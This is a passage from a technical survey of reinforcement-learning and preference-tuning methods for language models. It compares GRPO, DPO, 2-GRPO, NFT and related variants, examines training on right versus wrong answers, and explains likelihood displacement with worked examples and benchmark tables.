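The standard deviation of the rewards is sd = √(k(G − k)) / G. This makes A₊ = (G − k)/(G · sd) and A₋ = −k/(G · sd). Both terms then have a coefficient of size k(G − k)/(G² · sd), which equals sd, and the update becomes

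g = sd × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The right answers and the wrong answers always contribute the same total, however many of each the group contains. In the pencil problem, the three right answers contribute 3 × 1.29 / 8 = 0.48, and the five wrong ones contribute 5 × 0.77 / 8 = 0.48.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for any group size and any model. The result covers the first update on a fresh batch, when every ratio is 1 and the clip is inactive, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

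The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ also equals the right answer's gradient minus the wrong answer's, averaged over all 15 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. DPO follows this gradient difference for each pair, with a weight that starts at 0.5 for every pair. So if DPO trains on all 15 pairs and both methods use whole-answer log-probabilities, their first steps on the pencil problem point in the same direction.

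The steps can still differ over many prompts, because the methods give prompts different amounts of influence. The table shows each prompt's influence at the first step, relative to that of a prompt with four right answers out of eight.

| Right answers in eight | DPO, fixed number of pairs per prompt | DPO, every pair | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
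| 2 or 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 or 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on every pair weights a prompt by its number of pairs, k(G − k). RLOO gives prompts the same relative weights, and so does Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. So at the first step, DPO on every pair is closer to Dr. GRPO than to GRPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that RLOO maximises the success rate p, while GRPO with large groups maximises 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so compared with RLOO, GRPO weights a small gain 4.6 times as heavily on a problem with a 5% success rate and twice as heavily on one with a 50% success rate.

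Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. The difference was smaller in a simulation with eight answers per problem, where the shares were 14.3% for Dr. GRPO and 17.0% for GRPO. In that simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Each simulated problem had a single adjustable number of its own, so unlike in a language model, learning one problem could not help or harm another.

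When all the answers in a group get the same mark, the standard deviation of the marks is zero and the group provides no training signal for GRPO, just as it provides no pair for DPO. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math problems would produce such a group with eight answers per problem, and 17% with 64. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards these groups and samples replacements.

### Two rollouts instead of sixteen

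If the group exists to supply a contrast, one right and one wrong answer should be enough. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* with 2-GRPO, which samples two answers per prompt. If one is right and the other wrong, the right answer gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one gets −1; otherwise both get zero.

Its theoretical case rests on variance. If g₊ is the gradient of a right answer and g₋ that of a wrong one, then

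Var(g₊ − c g₋) = Var(g₊) + c² Var(g₋) − 2c Cov(g₊, g₋)

Subtracting the wrong answer's gradient from the right answer's cancels noise they share. Wu and colleagues argue that they share a lot of it, because the same model wrote both answers to the same prompt. With the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − κ² times that of g₊ alone, where κ is the correlation between the two gradients.

However, GRPO always uses c = 1. If the two gradients are equally noisy, the variance is then 2(1 − κ) times that of g₊, so it falls only when κ exceeds 0.5. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 60%, while one of 0.3 would raise it by 40%. Wu and colleagues support the argument with training results rather than measurements of κ.

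They also argue that the noise in an update depends on the total number of rollouts in a batch, not on the number per prompt. Their 16-GRPO batches had 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and their 2-GRPO batches had 256 prompts with two rollouts each, so both had 512 rollouts. Each model trained for ten passes through about 7,500 problems. Because 2-GRPO made an eighth as many updates, they gave it eight times the learning rate.

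They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Each benchmark score is the mean accuracy over 32 sampled answers per problem, and the accuracy figures below are averages of the five scores.

| Model and training problems | Untrained | 2 rollouts | 16 rollouts | Hours, 2 against 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
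| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that training with two rollouts achieved 98.1% of the overall performance of 16-GRPO, with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes the accuracy the models had before training. Two rollouts kept about 94% of the improvement in the table overall, and 85% for the distilled model. On AIME 2025, the distilled model's pass@32 rose from 42.8% to 56.4% with sixteen rollouts but only to 46.8% with two. The gap is about three problems out of 30, so it may be partly chance.

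Two rollouts could plausibly be too few for problems that the model rarely solves. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of rollouts, many small groups are at least as likely to produce a right answer as a few large ones, provided the model doesn't get worse during training. In their main experiments, however, 2-GRPO sampled each problem only 20 times over ten passes, while 16-GRPO sampled it 160 times. For a problem with a steady 1% success rate, the chance of at least one right answer would be 18% with 20 samples and 80% with 160.

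Using only two rollouts also changes the objective. Wu and colleagues show that the average advantage in 2-GRPO is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, without the division by √(p(1 − p)). On average, 2-GRPO therefore maximises the success rate itself, as RLOO and Dr. GRPO do, and gives less weight than 16-GRPO to very hard and very easy problems. Wu and colleagues call it an open question whether giving these problems more weight helps.

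Wu and colleagues also found 2-GRPO effective when they extended the comparison to geometry problems with diagrams and to programming. In a longer run on MATH, they sampled replacements for groups without a contrast, and 2-GRPO then beat 16-GRPO in less time. These results are good evidence that GRPO does not need an accurate estimate of each problem's pass rate. They are weaker evidence that GRPO is DPO, because every run used GRPO's ratios and clipping rather than DPO's loss.

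### How far the equivalence goes

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that DPO shares GRPO's pairwise optimisation direction, and they use this to justify DPO as a cheaper way to train agents that call tools over several turns. The two methods do share a direction, but after the first step they differ in the following ways.

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
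| Weight of a pair | Falls as the gap between its log-ratios grows | Same for every pair from a prompt, set by the pass rate |
| Limit on one batch | None in the loss | Clip on each token's ratio to the sampling model |
| Reference model | Part of every pair's weight | Separate KL penalty, which some recipes drop |
| What the loss improves | Fit to the preference labels | A function of the success rate |

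**Pair weights.** Suppose the model has learned to avoid 4 + 12 − 9 but still often stops at 48. DPO gives little weight to a pair containing the first mistake and much more to a pair containing the second. GRPO gives both mistakes the same advantage if they appear in the same group. But the first mistake rarely appears when GRPO samples new answers, so sampling has some of the same effect as DPO's weight. The weight matters more with a fixed set of stored pairs, because the first mistake keeps appearing there even after the model has learned to avoid it.

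DPO's updates weaken as the model widens the gap between two whole answers, measured relative to the reference model. GRPO clips the probability ratio of each token, measured relative to the model that wrote the batch, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves in total. The upper and lower limits can differ. Wu and colleagues set them at 0.8 and 1.28, so training stops raising a token in a right answer once its probability has risen by 28%, and stops lowering a token in a wrong answer once its probability has fallen by 20%.

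Without the KL penalty, GRPO's loss no longer uses the starting model. Standard DPO cannot drop its reference model this way, because the weight it gives each preference pair depends on the log-ratios between the policy and the reference. Iterative DPO replaces the reference between rounds, which makes the reference more like GRPO's π_old, which is also updated during training.

DPO and RLOO optimise different objectives. DPO's loss measures how well the model fits the preference labels. When a verifier supplies the labels, the loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap between correct and incorrect answers grows relative to the reference model. This problem led to IPO. RLOO's update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the success rate, whatever the labels in a particular group.

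Mroueh proves a stronger result for GRPO with a KL penalty and no clipping. If each iteration finds the best possible policy, the success rate on a prompt follows

p_new = 1 / ( 1 + [(1 − p_ref)/p_ref] · exp( −1 / (β √(p_old(1 − p_old) + e)) ) )

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Any success rate at which this process settles is higher than the reference model's, provided that p_ref is neither 0 nor 1. With p_ref = 0.375 and β = 1, the formula takes the pencil problem to 83%, 89% and 94% in three iterations, and then close to 100%. The objective from which DPO starts has its optimum at 62% with the same reference and the same β. The difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies the reward as the answers become more alike. The same value of β therefore restrains the two methods by very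 different amounts.

Real training improves the model far less than the formula predicts. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with β = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. For a problem with a 21% success rate, the formula would predict nearly 100% after one iteration. Problems that the model never solved at the start barely improved, as the theory predicts. A revised version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) extends the proof of improvement to rewards without the division and to a KL penalty measured from the previous model.

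### Methods in between

Researchers have built several methods that combine parts of the two families, and some of their experiments help to show which differences matter.

**ConSPO** (Contrastive Sequence-level Policy Optimization) keeps GRPO's fresh groups but replaces its objective. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) makes two criticisms of GRPO. It trains on clipped ratios instead of the likelihoods that govern what the model writes, and it gives all right answers in a group the same weight, however close they are to the wrong ones. ConSPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, ℓ̄, and maximises

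J = average over right answers i of τ log [ e^((ℓ̄ᵢ − m)/τ) / ( e^((ℓ̄ᵢ − m)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(ℓ̄ⱼ/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over the wrong answers, m is a margin that grows early in training, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The loss pushes a right answer's score up harder when it is close to the wrong answers' scores, and pushes higher-scoring wrong answers down harder. With one right and one wrong answer, this is the SimPO loss, apart from constants.

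ConSPO beat GRPO on every model tested. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.0% with GRPO to 44.4% with ConSPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 60.2% to 63.0% for one with 32 billion. Tests on the smaller model separate the two changes:

| | Scores from clipped ratios | Scores from log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO's equal weights | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| ConSPO's contrastive objective | 43.4% | 44.4% |

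The paper attributes the result in the bottom row to weights that depend on the scores, but its settings make that doubtful. With τ = 10, two wrong answers with average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.7 get weights only 5% apart. With ratio scores the weights differ even less, because every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch. Yet this version still gained 3.4 points over GRPO.

The objective also gives more weight to groups with more wrong answers, and this effect is much larger. When scores are nearly equal, a group's total weight is close to n/(n + 1), where n is its number of wrong answers. A group of eight with one right answer gets 0.88, and one with seven right answers gets 0.50. GRPO gives both 0.33. ConSPO's gain may therefore come mostly from giving hard problems more influence. Running GRPO with ConSPO's prompt weights would show whether it does, but the paper does not include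 that experiment.

The other change, from ratios to log-probabilities, added 2.7 points with equal weights and 1.0 with the contrastive objective. Both scores have the same gradient at the first update on a batch, so any real benefit must arise in later updates, where ratios drift and clipping takes effect. The paper reports each method's best result among checkpoints tested every 100 steps, which makes small differences less reliable.

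**Negative-aware Fine-Tuning** (NFT) reaches GRPO's update from supervised learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*. They treat the sampling model as a mixture of a policy that writes its right answers and one that writes its wrong answers:

π_old = p π₊ + (1 − p) π₋, so π₋ = (π_old − p π₊) / (1 − p)

The formula expresses the wrong-answer policy π₋ in terms of the right-answer policy π₊, so a single network can learn from both kinds of answer by maximum likelihood. Training raises π₊ on right answers and π₋ on wrong ones, and raising π₋ on an answer lowers π₊ on the same answer.

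At the first update on a batch, the loss pushes each wrong answer to the pencil problem down p/(1 − p) = 0.6 times as hard as it pushes each right one up. The total push on the five wrong answers therefore equals the total on the three right ones, and the update is again proportional to s̄₊ − s̄₋. Multiplying each prompt's loss by √((1 − p)/p) makes the update identical to GRPO's.

NFT and GRPO differ once the model has moved away from the one that wrote the batch. If a wrong answer has become half as likely, NFT's push on it has fallen from 0.6 to 0.23, whereas GRPO's clip would already have cut the push to zero. In experiments on mathematics with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT matched or beat GRPO and DAPO, and clearly beat fine-tuning on right answers alone. Using the wrong answers in training therefore mattered more than whether the method was labelled supervised or reinforcement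 learning.

*GIFT* (2025) applies DPO's implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, to a whole group of fresh answers. It standardises the implicit rewards and the verifier's rewards within the group, then trains the model to minimise the squared difference between them. DPO removes the normaliser term β log Z(x) by taking the difference within a pair, and GIFT removes it by subtracting the group's mean, so the cancellation that makes DPO practical does not require pairs.

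***AMIR-GRPO*** (2026) keeps the GRPO loss and adds a DPO-style term for pairs of higher- and lower-reward answers from the same group. It scored higher than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks without extra labels, which suggests that adding margin-sensitive pair weights to GRPO's equal ones can help. But the extra term also penalises low-reward answers more strongly in general, so the gain may not come from the margins.

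## What a model gains from training on wrong answers

A model can improve by imitating only its right answers, as it does in methods such as STaR. Contrastive losses and policy optimisation add a negative gradient, the part of the update that lowers the likelihood of a wrong or rejected answer. Researchers have measured this gradient's contribution by removing it and by training with it alone.

### Early tests on preference data

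When Tajwar, Singh and colleagues published *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), researchers disagreed about whether preference tuning needed reinforcement learning, or whether contrastive losses or plain fine-tuning on good answers would be enough. The study ran some of the first controlled comparisons of these methods. It separated the effect of the negative gradient from the effect of on-policy sampling, which means training on new answers from the current model.

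The smallest test was a toy problem with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and answers ten tokens long. It had two versions, one where the starting policy rarely produced the best answers and one where it often did. All the methods in the negative-gradient test learned from stored answers. IPO found a better policy than fine-tuning on the best answers did. When fine-tuning also included a term that lowered the likelihood of the worse answers, most of the gap closed. The advantage of a negative gradient was smaller when the starting policy often produced good answers.

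The same pattern appeared when Tajwar and colleagues rewarded language models for the length of their answers. DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on the preferred answers when the reward favoured very short answers, which the model seldom wrote, but the two did about equally well when the reward favoured answers of average length. DPO also beat fine-tuning on two general preference datasets, with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On-policy sampling helped in the same situations as the negative gradient, and DPO on newly sampled answers did best in the short-answer tests. None of these tasks involved reasoning errors that a verifier had marked.

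To explain the results, Tajwar and colleagues distinguish mode-covering from mode-seeking objectives, where a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Let q be the ideal policy and p the current one. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers reduces KL(q ‖ p), which is large if p misses any answer that q makes likely. Policy optimisation reduces KL(p ‖ q), which is large if p produces answers that q makes unlikely. For a model with one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step of size η changes each answer's log-probability as follows, apart from a constant shared by all answers:

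mode-covering: η (q − p)

mode-seeking: η p [ log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q) ]

Suppose a model solves the pencil problem by multiplying 30% of the time and by adding 12 four times 5% of the time, and makes a mistake otherwise. The ideal policy uses each right method 49% of the time. One step with η = 1 gives:

| Answer | Before | Mode-covering step | Mode-seeking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies (right) | 30% | 46% | 67% |
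| Adds 12 four times (right) | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Makes a mistake | 65% | 44% | 26% |

The mode-seeking step removes more of the mistakes, but most of the probability goes to the correct method that was already common. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the negative gradient in DPO and IPO has an effect similar to minimising KL(p ‖ q), although neither loss minimises this divergence on stored answers.

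### Training on only right or only wrong answers

A model that concentrates on one method could produce less varied answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting RLVR into two parts. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on right answers, each with a reward of +1, and negative sample reinforcement trains only on wrong answers, each with a reward of −1.

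They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and then drew 256 answers to each test problem:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@16 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
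| PPO | 76.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training only on wrong answers came within a point of PPO and GRPO on MATH pass@1. Training only on right answers also raised pass@1, but pass@256 fell by 5.7 points, so the model could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved given enough attempts. Entropy fell quickly in the right-only run and stayed near its original level in the wrong-only run, with PPO and GRPO in between.

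Zhu and colleagues say that training only on wrong answers improves pass@k at every k up to 256. On MATH, however, it only matched the untrained model at k = 128 and k = 256. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME 2025, the gain at k = 256 was two problems out of 30.

Penalising Qwen3-4B's mistakes was enough to bring out an ability it already had. The model can reason at length before it answers, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Before this training, the model solved 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt with the mode on. With the mode off, it reached 94.0% after training only on wrong answers and 93.9% after GRPO, while training only on right answers brought no improvement.

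Models trained only on wrong answers began to get worse after hundreds of updates. Weighted-REINFORCE, which also trains on right answers but multiplies their reward by 0.1, did not cause this decline. It matched PPO's pass@1 of 76.6% on MATH and kept pass@256 at 96.7%.

### Where the probability goes

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues worked out how one sampled token changes the logits. If the sampled token has probability p and another token v has probability π_v, the changes are proportional to:

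| Answer containing the token | Sampled token | Every other token |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +p(1 − p) | −p π_v |
| Wrong | −p(1 − p) | +p π_v |

These formulas use the plain probability p as the objective. Using the log-probability instead, or PPO's ratio at the first update on a batch, divides every entry of the gradient by p, which leaves its direction unchanged.

The example below applies one such step to the opening of the pencil problem, treating each opening as a single token:

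| Opening | Before | After reinforcing "4 × 12" | After penalising "4 + 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 (right) | 50% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 (right) | 20% | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| 4 + 12 (wrong) | 30% | 23.9% | 23.5% |

Both updates lower the probability of the mistake by about the same amount. Reinforcing one right opening also makes the other right opening less likely, whereas penalising the mistake makes that other opening slightly more likely.

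Because of the factor 1 − p, the penalty barely changes tokens to which the model already gives a probability near one. In a wrong solution, these include many ordinary words and correct steps, so training preserves much of what the model knows. An entropy bonus, another common way to preserve variety, lacks this safeguard. Zhu and colleagues show that it lowers the logits of confident tokens and raises those of implausible ones, whether or not they make sense in context.

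A penalty helps only if the model already gives the right alternative a reasonable probability. Suppose the model opens with "4 + 12" 30% of the time, with some other mistake 69.9% of the time, and with "4 × 12" only 0.1% of the time. The same penalty moves the lost probability to the other mistake, and "4 × 12" falls to 0.09%.

### The same objective with different noise

The baseline identity for REINFORCE implies that training only on right answers and training only on wrong answers would make identical updates if both had unlimited answers from the current model. Reinforcing an answer that uses "4 × 12" makes repeated addition less likely, but with unlimited samples, other answers would use repeated addition and reinforce it.

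The differences that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from using only a few samples, or from details such as clipping and averaging over an answer's length. When a model samples eight answers to a problem, it may miss some correct methods by chance. Right-only training favours the methods that appeared over those that didn't, and over many batches this can eliminate the rarer ones. It keeps updating the model even when all eight answers are right. Wrong-only training penalises whichever mistakes happen to be sampled, and makes no update when all eight answers are right.

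The relative value of right and wrong answers depends on the model's success rate. Right-only and wrong-only training produce the same average update, but if the gradients of single answers are about equally large, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to the success rate in right-only training and to the failure rate in wrong-only training. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, wrong-only updates then have about 19 times the variance of right-only ones, and at 95% the reverse is true. Wrong answers should therefore be most useful on problems the model usually solves. On problems it almost never solves, penalties mostly replace one mistake with another.

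### Where the model is weak

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, provide a test of this. They suspected that several surprising results in RLVR, including the success of wrong-only training, depended on using Qwen models for mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles, using DAPO with both kinds of answer or with only one:

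| Model and test | Untrained | Both | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

Training only on wrong answers produced almost the full gain for Qwen in mathematics but no gain on the SynLogic puzzles, which both models almost always failed at the start. It also slowed the loss of entropy on logic tasks, where accuracy was poor, but varied outputs are of little use if they are just different mistakes.

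Wu and colleagues conclude that training only on wrong answers works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. They classify Llama as weak at mathematics, yet training it only on wrong answers helped there slightly more than training it only on right ones. Llama could already solve about a third of the MATH-500 problems, so its starting success rate explains the result better than their classification does.

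Qwen had probably also seen some of the test problems before. Qwen2.5-7B completed 21% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. Wu and colleagues argue that memorisation is not the main cause, because wrong-only training also raised Llama's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2% on a puzzle set that showed no sign of memorisation.

### Disagreement about using one kind alone

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, and the results varied widely:

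- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** improved with either kind of answer alone, but less than with both.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's answers, got worse with either kind alone.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base** failed in two different ways. Right-only training shortened its answers until it guessed the result without reasoning, and wrong-only training led to garbled text.

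Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to repeated penalties on likely tokens, which gradually move probability to irrelevant ones. They also report that training on wrong answers promotes discovery, which they measure as the share of short token sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. Garbled text would also score highly on this measure, so a high score is weak evidence of new ways of reasoning.

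Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, got a different result with the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Training only on wrong answers left its AIME 2024 accuracy almost unchanged (55.3% before, 54.9% after) and raised its average on four benchmarks outside the training domain from 59.8% to 64.7%. Training on both right and wrong answers produced the same average. Training only on right answers reduced AIME accuracy to 49.2%.

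The two studies used different training problems and length limits, but the difference in how they scored answers may matter more. Mu and colleagues compared every answer with its whole group before removing one kind of answer, so a group with no right answers had no effect. Tang and colleagues' objective penalises every wrong answer, including those to problems the model cannot solve, where the noise is greatest. Neither paper tests this explanation.

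Mu and colleagues suggest that right answers help a model fit its training data and wrong ones help it generalise. The evidence that right answers improve fit is mixed. Training on right answers alone raised accuracy on a sample of the training problems from 54.5% to 59.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 70.4% to 68.8% for the larger model.

When the smaller model trained on only wrong answers for two stages and on both right and wrong answers for a third, it averaged 49.6% over ten tests, compared with 47.5% when every stage used both. The gain came mainly from a test of science and technical knowledge and from prompts with distracting text. On competition mathematics without distracting text, the model that started with only wrong answers scored slightly lower.

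### Choosing how much to penalise, and where

Training can also give right and wrong answers different weights. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives right answers much less weight than that, also beat DAPO by about a point on all three of their models. On SynLogic, where the model mostly fails, right answers contributed much more, so these ratios may not suit such tasks.

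Whether training on wrong answers preserves variety in a model's output depends on which tokens are penalised. Tang and colleagues found that penalising high-probability tokens raised entropy, because it made the model less certain of a mistake it was likely to make. Penalising tokens that were already unlikely lowered entropy.

A3PO initially doubles the weight of the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the least probable fifth in right ones, then returns the weights to normal over 200 steps. It beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on average across five benchmarks.

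*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that penalising a wrong answer can also make right answers less likely, because they share phrases and correct steps, such as the multiplication in an answer that stops at 48. The factor 1 − p protects a shared step only if the model is already nearly certain of it.

Lin and colleagues show how updates at two tokens interact in the model's final layer, whose weights are W:

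⟨∇_W ℓ₁, ∇_W ℓ₂⟩ = ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ · ⟨x₁, x₂⟩

Here ℓ is the loss at a token, x is the model's internal representation just before the final layer, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The angle brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. Two tokens with very similar representations can therefore interfere strongly with each other.

ResRL estimates this risk from the representations alone. For each prompt, it collects the representations of tokens in the right answers and finds the 64 directions that capture most of their variation. It then measures how much of each wrong-answer token's representation lies outside those directions. ResRL reduces the penalty on a token when little of its representation lies outside them, and keeps it near full strength when a lot does. Right answers keep a weight of 0.1, as in Weighted-REINFORCE.

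| Model | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, ResRL also raised pass@128 by 7% relative to Weighted-REINFORCE, so the improvement did not reduce variety. The gains were uneven, however. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% with ResRL and 55.4% with Weighted-REINFORCE.

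The results support sparing shared content, but a wrong step can have a representation similar to that of a correct one. The model may represent "4 × 12 = 46" much like "4 × 12 = 48", and ResRL could then spare the token that contains the mistake. Lin and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used too many directions, as the method then also captured features specific to errors and became less stable.

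### How far the results apply to DPO

Most of this evidence comes from policy optimisation. DPO needs a right answer in every pair, so it can't train on wrong answers alone without a change to the loss. The half of its gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability has the same effect on the logits as the penalty Zhu and colleagues analysed, scaled by β and the pair's weight, so their token-level analysis applies to that half too.

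The results on variety are less certain to carry over to training on stored pairs, which can keep penalising a mistake after the model has stopped making it. Iterative DPO with frequent new samples should behave most like policy optimisation.

The direct evidence for DPO comes from Tajwar and colleagues and from the reasoning experiments of Pang and colleagues. It mainly concerns the quality of single answers, and neither group measured pass@k at large k.

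Contrastive losses and reinforcement learning may also need different balances between right and wrong answers. The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO gives right answers more weight in training, while Weighted-REINFORCE gives them less. This is probably because DPO on its own had lowered the probability of their right answers, a problem known as likelihood displacement.

A recent method brings a wrong-only objective closer to DPO. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers verifiers that can reliably reject an answer but cannot confirm that one is right. In the pencil problem, a check that Tom has no more pencils than he bought would correctly reject 57 but accept the wrong answers 48, 37 and 7. The method lowers the likelihood of rejected answers relative to a reference model. It does not directly reinforce accepted answers, so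 it avoids rewarding mistakes that pass the check. As acknowledged in the paper, however, rejections alone do not determine where the removed probability should go.

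## Why lowering wrong answers can also lower right ones

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it also falls when the right answer merely loses less probability than the wrong one. With β = 0.1, these two outcomes have the same loss:

| Log-ratio of right answer | Log-ratio of wrong answer | Loss | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −8 | 0.313 | 7 times likelier | 3,000 times less likely |
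| −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 7 times less likely | 160,000 times less likely |

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the outcome in the second row, where training reduces the loss but makes the preferred answers less likely on average. Pang and colleagues had already seen this on GSM8K, where DPO alone lowered the probability of both right and wrong answers.

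A short calculation shows when it happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and the wrong answer. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so apart from a common factor

change in log π(y_w) = |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

change in log π(y_l) = g_w · g_l − |g_l|²

The right answer loses probability when g_w · g_l is larger than |g_w|². This happens only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the wrong answer's gradient is larger, as it often is when the wrong answer is longer or less likely. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their dot product is 1.2. The right answer's log-probability then falls by 0.2 and the wrong answer's by 2.8. The gap between them grows by 2.6, so the loss decreases.

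### Answers that share a representation

Razin and colleagues explain the overlap through the model's final layer. This layer produces the logits by multiplying the hidden representation of the text so far by a matrix W, which has one row for each token. When the two answers are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden representation along W_w − W_l, the preferred token's row minus the dispreferred token's row. This raises or lowers every other token's logit in proportion to the dot product of that token's row with W_w − W_l.

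A toy example with two numbers per row shows how lowering the probability of a wrong answer can also lower that of the right one. The first number represents negation and the second represents emphasis, and training changes only the hidden representation.

| Token | Row of W | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 85% | 41% |
| Never (rejected) | (1, 1) | 5% | 0.02% |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | 10% | 59% |

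"No" and "Never" share the negation, so it cancels and the difference between their rows is (0, −1). Moving the representation in that direction only removes emphasis. The logit of "No" doesn't change, the logit of "Never" falls, and the logit of "Yes" rises because its row points partly in the same direction. After the representation has moved by five times the difference, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, but the model's most likely reply is "Yes" instead of the intended "No".

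Razin and colleagues got the same result from real models. They trained each model on a single prompt, a statement that the model had to accept or reject in one token. They did this to exclude most of the causes that earlier papers had proposed for displacement: limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, and the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

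| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

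The shift in the third row is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. Razin and colleagues call such shifts benign, and call a shift "catastrophic" when the probability goes to much worse answers. Catastrophic shifts tended to happen when the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning. They also found displacement with IPO and in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage.

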